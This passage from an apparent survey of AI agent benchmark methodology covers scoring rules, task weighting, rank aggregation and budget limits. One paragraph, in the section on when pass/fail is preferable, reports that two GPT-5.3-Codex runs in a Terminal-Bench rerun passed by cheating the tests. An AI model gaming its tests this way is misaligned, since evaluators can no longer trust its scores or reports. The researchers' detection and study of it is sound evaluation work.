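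The table covers five benchmarks with a published measurement for every run, each scored in several ways. It gives the number of tiers among the top ten models, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency. "Capped" scoring gives partial credit up to the reference result, and "uncapped" scoring also gives extra credit for beating it.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Official score | Pass/fail | Capped | Uncapped |
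|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |

On ALE-Bench, partial credit below the reference does not help separate the best models because they already score above it. Credit for the margin above the reference restores all three tiers, even if everything below it counts as a fail. The third tier is uncertain because there are only 40 tasks. When Dong and colleagues resampled the tasks, the uncapped score gave at least two tiers in 99.6% of resamples, while pass/fail always gave one.

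The uncapped score did not help on every benchmark. On SWE-fficiency, pass/fail separates the seven models into four tiers, and partial credit below the reference adds a fifth. The official harmonic mean puts all seven in one tier because failed tasks dominate it. A continuous score can therefore distinguish fewer agents than a pass mark if it is averaged badly.

MLE-bench uses Kaggle's machine-learning competitions and counts a medal, which is still hard to win, as a pass. Pass/fail separates the leaders well, but the uncapped score does so poorly because a few extreme results add a lot of noise. Dong and colleagues calculate an index that is near 0 when the top five models clearly differ and near 1 when they are within noise of each other. On MLE-bench, it rises from 0.10 with pass/fail to 0.73 with the uncapped score. On METR's tasks, hardly any runs beat the human reference, and the published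 results are capped at that level anyway.

Many benchmarks that give partial credit also cap the score. PaperBench, in which agents replicate research papers, scores each attempt from 0 to 1 using a weighted list of pass/fail checks, according to *AgentTime* (2026). This score can distinguish an agent that finishes most of a replication from one that barely starts, but not two agents that both pass every check.

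### Measurements that Terminal-Bench discards

Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 compare a measured quantity with a limit, as the database task does. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of these 18, changing the tests only to print the quantity. Four models attempted each task three times in the same harness (156 runs in total). On pass/fail scores, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tied, and GPT-5.3-Codex was significantly worse than all three.

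On some tasks, the three tied models produced work of very different quality. On a task to speed up a portfolio calculation, all of their runs passed, but Opus had a median speedup of 10.9-fold, while the other two had median speedups of 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference solution. On another task, to recover a neural network, the median error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Across all four models, 69% of the passing runs beat the reference solution.

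These gaps are weaker evidence of which model is better overall. A test using the measured quantities separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass/fail. The extra pair was Opus and Gemini, and their difference was no longer significant when Dong and colleagues compared only passing runs. Three attempts per task are too few to determine the models' order.

Many tasks also have no quantity to recover. Dong and colleagues found no test of this kind in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. To give a graded score for a bug repair like the `kernS` one, a designer would have to change the task, for example by asking for faster code.

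### Why a higher pass mark is not enough

When agents bunch at the top, the usual response is to make the test harder. The effect is simple to test on ALE-Bench, because its recorded contest scores can be compared with any pass mark. Dong and colleagues split 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, then tried several pass marks on both groups.

| Scoring rule | Tiers, earlier top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task | Tiers, later top ten |
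|---|---|---|---|
| Match the median human | 1 | 9% | 1 |
| Match the contest winner | 1 | 89% | 2 |
| Mark that best separates the earlier models | 2 | 0% | 1 |
| Six marks per task | 2 | 0% | 3 |
| Clipped log-ratio | 2 | 0% | 3 |

A single pass mark is informative about agents that sometimes reach it and sometimes miss it. A mark at the contest winner's level begins to separate the newest models, but most earlier ones score zero and can't be told apart. If the mark is low enough to separate the earlier models, the later ones pass too often. Raising the mark shifts the range of ability the benchmark can distinguish but doesn't widen it. Setting a different mark for each task didn't solve this, but setting several marks on the same task did, because it gives credit at several levels. A continuous score takes this further.

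Dong and colleagues tested stricter marks on the same tasks. A new version of a benchmark usually brings new tasks as well, which could help in ways they did not test. They also had to estimate the release dates of 63 of the later models, but the contrast between pass/fail and the log-ratio held for the 32 with known dates.

### The log-ratio score

Dong and colleagues propose a score based on three values of a measured quantity: the agent's result *J*, a baseline *J*_base and a strong human or expert reference *J*_ref. A valid attempt scores

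*s* = min(3, max(0, log(*J*/*J*_base) / log(*J*_ref/*J*_base))).

An invalid attempt scores 0, and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. Suppose a program originally takes 80 seconds and an expert gets it down to 20. An agent that reaches 40 seconds scores 0.5, because it achieved one of the expert's two halvings. It scores 1 at 20 seconds, 1.5 at 10 and 2 at 5. The maximum score is 3, which it reaches at 1.25 seconds.

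The formula follows from two requirements. The score should not depend on whether the evaluator records seconds or milliseconds, so it can depend only on the ratio *x* = *J*/*J*_base, in which the unit cancels. Credit should also add up when improvements are combined, so that making a program twice as fast and then four times as fast again earns as much as making it eight times as fast in one step. If *f*(*x*) is the score, this means *f*(*xy*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm, *f*(*x*) = *k* log *x*. Setting *k* = 1/log(*J*_ref/*J*_base) gives the reference a score of 1.

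The second requirement matters because independence of units alone would still allow many other formulas. Some users will disagree with it, because cutting a program from 80 seconds to 40 earns the same credit as cutting it from 10 to 5, although it saves eight times as much time. A company that pays for computing by the hour, for example, would rather base credit on the seconds saved.

In a linear score, (*J* − *J*_base)/(*J*_ref − *J*_base), a few huge results can outweigh everything else because raw scores can differ widely, by a factor of about 10,000 on one ALE-Bench contest. The top 5% of tasks contribute 79% of the linear score but only 11% of the log-ratio score. Percentiles avoid extreme values, but an agent's percentile depends on which other models are in the pool, and adding or removing models can reverse the order of up to a third of the pairs.

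The cap at 3, which Dong and colleagues call a clip, limits the effect of tasks where the reference barely improves on the baseline. In one SWE-fficiency task, the expert made the program only 1.001 times as fast. Without a clip, an agent that doubled the program's speed would score log 2/log 1.001, or about 693, and this task would account for a third of the total score. With the clip and a floor at 0, a single result can change the average over *n* tasks by at most 3/*n*. Dong and colleagues admit that the number 3 is a convention. The clip affects only 4% of ALE-Bench runs, but without it the top ten earlier models fall into one tier instead of two. They also recommend excluding tasks with such weak references from the start.

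The log-ratio does not suit quantities without a natural zero, such as many Kaggle metrics. For those, Dong and colleagues use the linear score with the same floor and clip. The log-ratio's main advantage is that it can separate the leaders, and it does not overturn the broader ranking. Among the later ALE-Bench models, its Kendall correlation with the official contest rating is 0.94, compared with 0.91 for the median-human pass mark, and chance could explain the difference.

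### The dispute over sudden jumps in ability

Pass marks had already caused an argument about how language models improve. Suppose a task has 50 steps and every one must be right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, succeeds on about 0.5% of its attempts (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds on 60.5%. With partial credit for each correct step, the same improvement would raise the score only from 90% to 99%. On a test of 100 such tasks with no partial credit, the weaker model would also have a 60% chance of scoring zero, the same score as a model that can't do any of the steps.

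*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of metric had created many of these jumps in ability. GPT-3 models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when only an exactly correct answer counted. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted the wrong tokens (the chunks of text that a model writes) in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With enough extra test problems, they found that even the small models' exact-match accuracy was above chance.

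"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined the jumps in ability that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% occurred under two all-or-nothing metrics. The paper produced a similar jump in simple image models by setting a pass mark for how accurately a model reconstructs a picture. It did not claim that abilities can never appear suddenly.

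The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) replied that a sharp curve can matter even if the underlying improvement is smooth. An athlete's jumping height improves gradually with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises steeply. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, because one mistake in a long argument can ruin the rest. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei pointed to tasks, such as transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, that still showed a jump when he used softer metrics.

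Later experiments also found real jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two multiple-choice exams rose sharply once a model's training error fell below a threshold, even when the metric was the probability of the right answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point, and tested them on additions longer than any in their training data. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, successes and failures, and the clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. The share of successes rose gradually as the models got larger, so a researcher who trains only one model at each size may see a jump even though the chance of learning the skill changes smoothly.

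Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found something similar within single training runs. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the model's probability for the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved versions. The timing of this jump varied from run to run, but it came earlier on average in larger models.

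Graded metrics have had mixed success at forecasting. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied multiple-choice questions. On a science test, the probability that a model gave to the right answer closely tracked the computing power used to train it for about 90% of the questions. When they compared that probability with those of the wrong options, as multiple-choice scoring requires, this held for only 40%. Using a graded metric that included the wrong options did not restore the correlation. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which graded metrics made results on five benchmarks over 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the computing power. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice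 of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them.

### When pass or fail is the better choice

For some work, a nearly correct result is worthless. Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but any partial credit for it would be arbitrary and a poor measure of whether the model can add. The same goes for a payment to the wrong account or a proof with a gap in it. Wei adds that researchers work to raise whatever score a benchmark reports, so the metric should reward the result that people want.

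A pass/fail verdict can also be easier to check than a degree of quality. A reviewer can confirm that a program returns the right output without deciding how many points to deduct for a missing feature or how to time the program fairly on different machines. Pass rates are also simple to combine across different tasks because every pass counts the same. ALE-Bench's raw scores have no common range across problems, so *AgentTime* never presents them as percentages.

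Agents can exploit scores with or without a pass mark. In the Terminal-Bench rerun, two GPT-5.3-Codex runs passed by cheating the tests. Dong and colleagues spotted both because the printed quantities were suspiciously good, but a score with no pass mark would have rewarded the cheating even more. Their proposed design therefore keeps pass/fail as a first check. An attempt has to be valid before its quality earns any credit, and the benchmark reports the pass rate, with tiers, ahead of the average quality. It reports cost separately, so a low price cannot make up for poor work.

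## Which tasks are in the test and how they are weighted

The task list determines which results are included, before the metric and the pass mark determine how much each one counts. The task list also sets weights, whether or not the designer thinks about them.

### A plain average is already a weighting

In an invented example, agent A scores 90 on one task and 40 on another, and agent B scores 50 and 70. A leads with an average of 65 to B's 60. The designer then adds two near-copies of the second task, and each agent scores the same on the copies as on the original. A's average falls to (90 + 3 × 40)/4 = 52.5 and B's rises to (50 + 3 × 70)/4 = 65, so B now leads.

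A plain average weights every entry on the list equally, so adding the two copies cuts the first task's weight from 50% to 25%. A leads only while that weight is above 3/7, or about 43%, so it falls behind even though neither agent has changed.

Copies are harder to spot in real benchmarks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks. Two of the tasks use the same computer-generated pictures, one for counting objects and the other for judging distance, so these pictures get double weight. Models' scores on the distance task correlate negatively with their overall scores. *Vygotsky Distance* (2024) argues that almost identical tasks are common and that a smaller selection would often be enough. The Django repairs that make up nearly half of SWE-bench Verified are distinct tasks, but they act like copies to the extent that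 they all depend on the same skill.

When agents play against each other, the opponents take the place of the tasks. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three agents that behave like rock, paper and scissors. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 90% of the time. All three have the same rating under Elo, the system used in chess. If someone enters a second copy of C, B's rating rises by 63 points because B now has two easy opponents, and A's falls by 63 because A now has two hard ones. The new ratings predict that B beats A in about two-thirds of their games, although A still wins 90% of them.

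### Nash averaging

A designer could look for copies and delete them by hand. Balduzzi and colleagues instead proposed a method, Nash averaging, that derives the weights from the results. In a slightly simplified form that leads to the same weights, it has four steps:

1. Make a table of scores on a common scale, with a row for each agent and a column for each task.
2. Imagine a game in which one player picks an agent and the other picks a task, neither knowing the other's choice. The first player wins the agent's score on that task and the second loses the same amount. Both may choose at random, with whatever probabilities they like.
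3. Find the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If there are several, take the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.
4. Use the second player's probabilities as the task weights, and give each agent its weighted average.

In the two-task example, if the first task has weight *q*, A scores 40 + 50*q* and B scores 70 − 20*q*. The second player chooses *q* to minimize the higher score, which is lowest when the two scores are equal, at *q* = 3/7. Both agents then score 61.4, so they tie under Nash averaging.

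Adding exact copies of the second task gives the second player no new options, because choosing a copy has the same result as choosing the original. The total weight on the second task and its copies therefore stays at 4/7. Spreading that weight evenly gives each of the three versions 4/21, and both agents still score 61.4.

Balduzzi and colleagues also give an example with three agents, in which adding a near-copy of one task reverses the ranking. Solving the game for their scores gives the last column below, which is the same with and without the near-copy.

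| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near-copy of task 3 | Average of three | Average of four | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 | 85.06 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 | 85.00 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 | 85.06 |

The equilibrium puts about 70% of the weight on task 1 and 30% on task 3. The near-copy gets no weight, so it cannot affect the result. This is partly luck, since the guarantee covers only exact copies. A small change in the scores can change the weights a lot. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, an arbitrarily small change moves one agent from a three-way tie to last place, well behind the other two.

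### Objections to the equilibrium weights

Task 2 also has zero weight in the table, although it is A's best task. The second player never picks it because tasks 1 and 3 are enough to hold the agents' scores down. The Nash average would not help a buyer whose work is mostly like task 2.

Tasks that every agent fails cause a worse problem. On SWE-bench Verified, the second player would choose only from the 51 tasks that none of the top ten agents solved, so all ten would score zero. A designer would have to remove those tasks first, although a benchmark needs some unsolved tasks to distinguish between future agents.

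The weights also depend on which agents take part. Suppose agent D joins A and B in the two-task example and scores 60 on the first task and 90 on the second. The second player now has to limit D's score as well, so the weight on the first task rises from 43% to 62.5%. A and D tie at 71.25, although D's plain average is 10 points higher than A's. B falls to 57.5. It was tied with A before D joined, and neither agent's task scores have changed.

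Such ties follow from the method, because every agent that the first player uses at equilibrium gets the same score. This affects how to interpret Balduzzi and colleagues' main application, which compared 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human baseline tied for first under Nash averaging, although published averages had suggested that the best programs were better than people. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the collection contains too many games that suit current programs and too few that test specifically human skills. The tie is good evidence that people still did comparatively well on some games, but much weaker evidence that they were as good as the best programs overall, because the method gives most games little or no weight.

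Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging takes control away from users, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights. A company that knows how often each kind of task comes up should use those frequencies as weights. Nash averaging is more useful for checking whether a ranking depends on repeated tasks.

### Weighting every possible task

Another idea is to fix the weights in advance by including every task that a computer could pose. Legg and Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is any program that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The score of an agent with policy π (its rule for choosing actions) is

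Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(ν)) *V*(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν. *V*(π, ν) is the total reward that the agent can expect in ν, which lies between 0 and 1. *K*(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces ν. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case.

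The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the formula needs a reference machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. Changing the machine changes *K* by at most a constant, because a program can run on a different machine if a translator of fixed length is added. For many purposes this difference hardly matters, but *K* is an exponent in the formula, so a constant number of extra bits multiplies a weight by a constant factor.

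Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this factor can decide the score. Their version of the measure counts later rewards less, so that even an endless stream of rewards totals between 0 and 1. For any agent, one can define an environment that gives zero reward forever after that agent's first action and full reward forever after any other first action. Some reference machine gives this environment 99% of the weight and all the others the remaining 1%. Under that machine, the agent scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The new machine only has to make the programs for the other environments about seven bits longer, since 2⁻⁷ is just under 1%.

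The trap works even on AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score under its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter also proved the reverse, that any policy a computer can carry out gets nearly the maximum score under some reference machine. That machine puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no reward ever again once it deviates. Even an agent that does nothing can therefore be rated almost perfectly intelligent.

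Rankings on practical tests need not be arbitrary. Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, and no benchmark designer would give 99% of the weight to a task that depends on the agent's first keystroke. Also, if one agent is at least as good as another on every task, which may well happen on a finite list of real tasks, no reweighting can put it behind. This can't happen with the universal measure, which covers all computable environments, because for any agent that does better than another in one environment, Leike and Hutter can construct a different environment where it does worse.

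The result rules out a neutral weighting of all possible tasks, so the designer has to decide which work matters. Leike and Hutter considered requiring that the machine have a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

### Combining rankings instead of scores

A designer can also discard the scores and keep only the order of the agents on each task, like a voter's ranking of candidates. HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, ranks models this way by win rate, the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task.

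In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such voting rule has a defect. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem for benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. If the tasks can rank the models in any way whatever, no rule for combining their rankings into one can meet all three of these conditions:

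- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
- No single task dictates the overall order whatever happens on the others.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and other entrants make no difference.

Win rates violate the third condition, as an example from Zhang and Hardt illustrates. Three models, K, L and M, are tested on nine tasks. They finish in the order K, L, M on four tasks; L, M, K on three; and M, K, L on two. K and L each win 10 of their pairwise comparisons and M wins 7, so K and L tie for first. Then a fourth model is added that loses to L on all nine tasks but to K on only six, so L gains nine wins and K gains six. L now ranks above K, although the order of K, L and M has not changed on any task.

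Deciding each pair by majority vote avoids this problem, because other models don't affect the result. But in the same example the votes produce no ranking, because K beats L on six tasks to three, L beats M on seven to two, and M beats K on five to four.

Both problems occur in real results. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied HELM's results for 23 language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. They treated each metric, such as accuracy, speed or answer length, as a voter. In 51 subjects, they found a set of three metrics whose majority votes form a cycle, such as model A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. When they ranked models by their average place across metrics, adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects. In world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus dropped from third to fifth when Llama 2 was added, although Llama 2 was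 less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison.

Gordienko and colleagues searched for these cases and counted the subjects with at least one, so a typical comparison may have none. They also found conditions under which majority voting works. One is that all the models can be put in a single order where each voter has a favourite and, on either side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. Voters on a left-to-right political scale meet this condition if they prefer the nearest candidate. In HELM's data, the condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics the researchers tried.

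An ordinary average of pass rates uses the size of the differences between agents as well as their order, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to it, and adding an agent does not change the order of the others. But the designer has to assume that a point is worth the same on every task. This is reasonable for 500 bug repairs, each scored pass or fail. It is harder to defend when the score averages a pass rate, a speedup and a game score, because the measure with the widest range can dominate. Leaderboards that merge several benchmarks often use ranks instead for this reason, and then a new agent can change the order of the agents above it.

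### Diverse tasks or a stable ranking

Rankings based on average scores can also shift after changes that ought to be irrelevant, and Zhang and Hardt measured this effect. One change was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models without favouring any of them, so their expected order on that task stays the same. In the two-task example, A leads by 40 points on the first task and B by 30 on the second. If coin tosses replace more than a quarter of the verdicts on the first task, A's expected lead there drops below 30 points, and B ranks first overall. For benchmarks that combine rankings, Zhang and Hardt tested how far adding weaker models could change the order of the best fifth.

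They compared this sensitivity with a benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and 1 if the rankings disagree as much as random ones would. Across 18 benchmarks of language and vision models, the more diverse ones tended to be more sensitive. A benchmark that repeats a single task has no diversity and no sensitivity, and one with random rankings has the most of both. No real benchmark was less sensitive, for its level of diversity, than a straight line between these two extremes would predict.

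Zhang and Hardt measure sensitivity as the largest reshuffle of the ranking that irrelevant changes can cause, so accidental changes would usually alter it less. The trade-off between diversity and stability is not a reason to prefer uniform tasks, because one task copied a hundred times gives a very stable ranking of only a single skill. If different agents do best on different tasks in a diverse benchmark, the overall order depends on weights that perhaps no reader would choose, so separate scores for each kind of task are more useful.

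### How much real rankings depend on the tasks

Balduzzi and colleagues write each score as the agent's general skill minus the task's difficulty, plus a remainder for how well the agent suits that task. If the remainders are all zero, the gap between two agents is the same on every task, and no choice of weights can change their order. Otherwise, the gap between their overall scores is the difference in general skill plus a weighted average of the differences between their remainders.

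In the two-task example, A's advantage in general skill is 5 points. The remainders add 35 points to A's lead on the first task and subtract 35 on the second, so the winner depends on the weights. If B scored 40 points lower on both tasks, the remainders would stay the same, but A's advantage in general skill would be 45 points and A would win under any weights. A common factor therefore makes rankings much more robust to the choice of weights when the agents differ a lot in general skill than when they are close.

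"The Benchmark Lottery", by Dehghani and colleagues, describes how much a model's success depends on the tasks that researchers happen to adopt. They ranked about 55 language models by their scores on every possible subset of SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks that was standard at the time. The 70 subsets of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of those subsets gave different orders for the top three. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, removing one task changed the winner in two of the four cases the paper lists.

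These comparisons predate today's agents, and many of the SuperGLUE models were variations on the same design, so small differences between tasks can easily change the winner. The effect looks smaller when measured by correlation across the whole ranking. In Dehghani and colleagues' analysis of 32 models on VTAB, the average Kendall correlation between a single task and the full benchmark was about 0.60, although it was negative for some tasks. For the whole group of tasks about the structure of a scene, it was about 0.7.

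Rank correlations between benchmarks cover a similar range for agents in 2026. Exgentic compared agents on six very different benchmarks and found correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Static Leaderboards*). On Kendall's scale, 0.32 would mean that about a third of all pairs of agents swap places from one benchmark to another, and 0.85 that about one pair in 13 does. The Exgentic team concluded that current agents are optimized for particular kinds of tasks and do not generalize robustly. Correlations alone cannot show whether rankings differ because of real differences in skill or because of fitting to a particular test. Even the lowest correlation is positive, so agents that do well on one benchmark tend to do at least somewhat better on the others.

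Gordienko and colleagues cite two recent analyses that found a stronger common factor, with a few underlying dimensions, sometimes nearly a single one, accounting for performance across many benchmarks. Within one benchmark, a well-chosen subset of tasks can often rank agents in much the same order as the full set. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, subsets of medium-difficulty tasks kept a rank correlation with the full benchmark above 0.87 even in the worst case, as long as the benchmark had enough such tasks. SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, had only a handful, and its worst case was 0.56. For random subsets of SciCode, the correlation fell as low as −0.19. Tasks that nearly all agents pass or nearly all fail do little to separate the agents, so a random subset may contain hardly any useful tasks.

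These findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Task choice matters little for separating strong agents from weak ones, or for comparing agents on tasks that need similar skills. It matters a lot for the order of the top agents, which are close in general skill, and for whether a ranking holds for a different kind of work. A company that wants an agent only for customer support would choose badly if it used the overall CRM-Agent-Bench ranking, even if that ranking is stable, because the best system for customer support, Muse Glimmer 30B, is only twelfth overall.

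### Work that never becomes a task

Reweighting can't account for tasks that are missing from the test. Suppose a share *m* of the target distribution is missing, and one agent leads another by *g* points on the part that the test covers. The second agent is better overall if it leads by more than *g*(1 − *m*)/*m* points on the missing part. On Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.8 points. If those tasks perfectly represented 90% of a company's repairs, Sol would be the better choice if it led by more than 7.2 points on the other 10%.

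Evaluations most often leave out work that has no clear right answer. SWE-bench kept only code changes that made a failing test pass, so its scores don't measure how well an agent can redesign a confusing menu, choose which of 20 bugs to fix first, or advise against a feature a customer has requested.

Screening can remove difficulties that are common in everyday use. OpenAI's reviewers looked for SWE-bench tasks with unclear instructions to exclude them, which makes the test fairer. But real users often give unclear instructions, and a good agent asks what they mean. A test made up of clearly specified tasks cannot show whether an agent would ask or guess.

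Tests made up of single requests also don't show how agents handle a longer conversation. Patel and colleagues describe two ways of organizing an agent for industrial maintenance that scored similarly on single requests. From the second to the fifth request in a conversation, however, one took 4.2 times as long to respond as the other because of how they reused earlier results. They argue that about twelve such dimensions matter in deployment and that no single benchmark covers more than four or five, though they call the number twelve a working hypothesis.

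The format of the tasks can also favour one kind of system. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, require a model to relate two pieces of text to each other. Dehghani and colleagues point out that this suits Transformers, the design behind today's language models, because they can compare every word in one text with every word in the other. They suggest that researchers might have put more effort into other designs if GLUE had used equally plausible tasks of another kind.

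A random sample of jobs can miss rare situations. If a situation comes up once in a thousand jobs, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of not containing it. A rare situation can still be important, such as an instruction that would delete a company's only backup. Designers therefore have to add such cases deliberately. They also have to report them separately, because one task in a list of 500 is worth only 0.2 points out of 100.

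## How much time, money and software support agents get

Agents can rank differently on the same tasks with a one-hour limit than with a one-day limit. Some agents do most of their useful work early, while others keep improving as long as the evaluator pays for more time. The harness also affects what a model achieves with a given budget, and it may suit some models better than others.

### Scores as curves

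An agent's score depends on how much money, time or tokens it may use, so its performance is a curve. Most leaderboards show one point from each agent's curve. In this invented example, agent A gains 5 points each time its budget grows tenfold, and agent B gains 20. Human experts score zero on budgets of $10 or less, then gain 40 points with each tenfold increase.

| Budget | Agent A | Agent B | Human experts |
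|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| $10 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| $100 | 50 | 65 | 40 |
| $1,000 | 55 | 85 | 80 |

Agent A leads on budgets below $10 and agent B on budgets above it. When the curves of score against budget cross like this, neither agent is better overall, and whoever sets the budget decides which one ranks first. If B scored higher at every budget, the choice of budget could only change the size of B's lead.

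A review by METR lists ten ways to summarize such curves. The most common is the score at fixed expenditure, which is the height of the curve at one budget. It works well if the curve flattens early, because any budget past that point gives about the same score. But it doesn't show how the score changes with budget, such as B's rise from 25 to 85.

The expenditure at fixed score is the smallest budget with which an agent reaches a chosen target. A reaches 40 points for $1 and B for about $5.60. To reach 50 points, A needs $100 and B only about $18, so the choice of target can also decide which agent ranks first. This measure ignores any points above the target, and it has no finite value for an agent that never reaches it. METR notes that new models often achieve scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price. The falling cost of reaching an easy target doesn't capture that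 improvement.

The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as people who spend the same amount:

sup{*x* ≥ 0 : *s*_agent(*x*) ≥ *s*_human(*x*)}.

The expenditure horizon is about $190 for A and $1,800 for B. It reflects the whole curve but doesn't show A's lead on small budgets. It also depends on an estimate of how well people do. It becomes unstable if the agent and human curves have similar slopes, and it has no finite value for an agent that beats people at every budget.

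An agent's score after the first day of a week-long run can differ from its score on a one-day test, because it may plan differently when it expects to have a week. This makes it harder to measure how scores change with the time allowed. METR recommends telling both agents and people their budget in advance.

### Token limits that cut answers off

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four language models at seven answer-length limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). The table gives the leading model at four of the limits. An asterisk marks a lead over second place that is not statistically significant.

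| Token limit | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 21.3% | LLaMA-3 8B, 7.1%* |
| 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2%* | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 49.4% | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% |
| 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% |
| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8%* | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0%* |

On GSM8K, LLaMA-3.3 70B beats GPT-OSS 20B by about 14 points at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS ranks first at 4,096 tokens. Both leads are significant. On GPQA-Diamond, the smallest of the four models leads at 512 tokens.

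The scoring counts an answer as wrong if the token limit cuts it off, which affects some models much more than others. Even at 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B failed to finish 59.7% of its GPQA-Diamond answers, compared with 0.5% for LLaMA-3.3 70B. To control for this, Guedes de Souza and Panisson compared the models only on questions that all four had finished. GPT-OSS still led Qwen on GSM8K at 4,096 tokens, by 95.9% to 93.2%. But on MATH-500 Qwen came first with 86.7%, so GPT-OSS's lead there under the original scoring came from finishing more of its answers.

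These controls apply at the largest limit, so they don't show that LLaMA reasons better than GPT-OSS at 256 tokens. LLaMA may just write shorter answers, which the design of the experiment makes likely. The models always chose the most probable next token, and the limit only determined where the text stopped. A model should therefore write the same text at every limit and only finish more answers at a larger one.

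Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that models sometimes lose a correct answer when the limit rises. For LLaMA-3 8B on GPQA-Diamond, this happened on 19.1% of questions, even after they excluded answers that had been cut off. They attribute it to overthinking, but small variations between runs on the provider's servers may be a better explanation, because a larger limit should not change an answer that was already complete.

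The reversals still matter to users who face a real limit. An application that must reply within 256 tokens needs a concise model, because it can't use an answer that takes 2,000. Guedes de Souza and Panisson similarly argue that it is legitimate to test models either under a token limit or with as many tokens as they need.

For agents, the evidence of reversals is weaker. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) gave ten models 4, 10 or 20 minutes to build a predictor for each of four data-science competitions. MiniMax-M2.1 led at all three limits in a competition about pedestrian traffic, but in one about bank customers it led at 4 minutes and GPT-OSS 120B led at 20. The instructions changed along with the time limit, so time alone may not explain the change of leader. Results were also noisy. In 17 of the 40 model-competition pairs, the median result got worse at some point as the limit rose.

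### Budgets of millions of tokens

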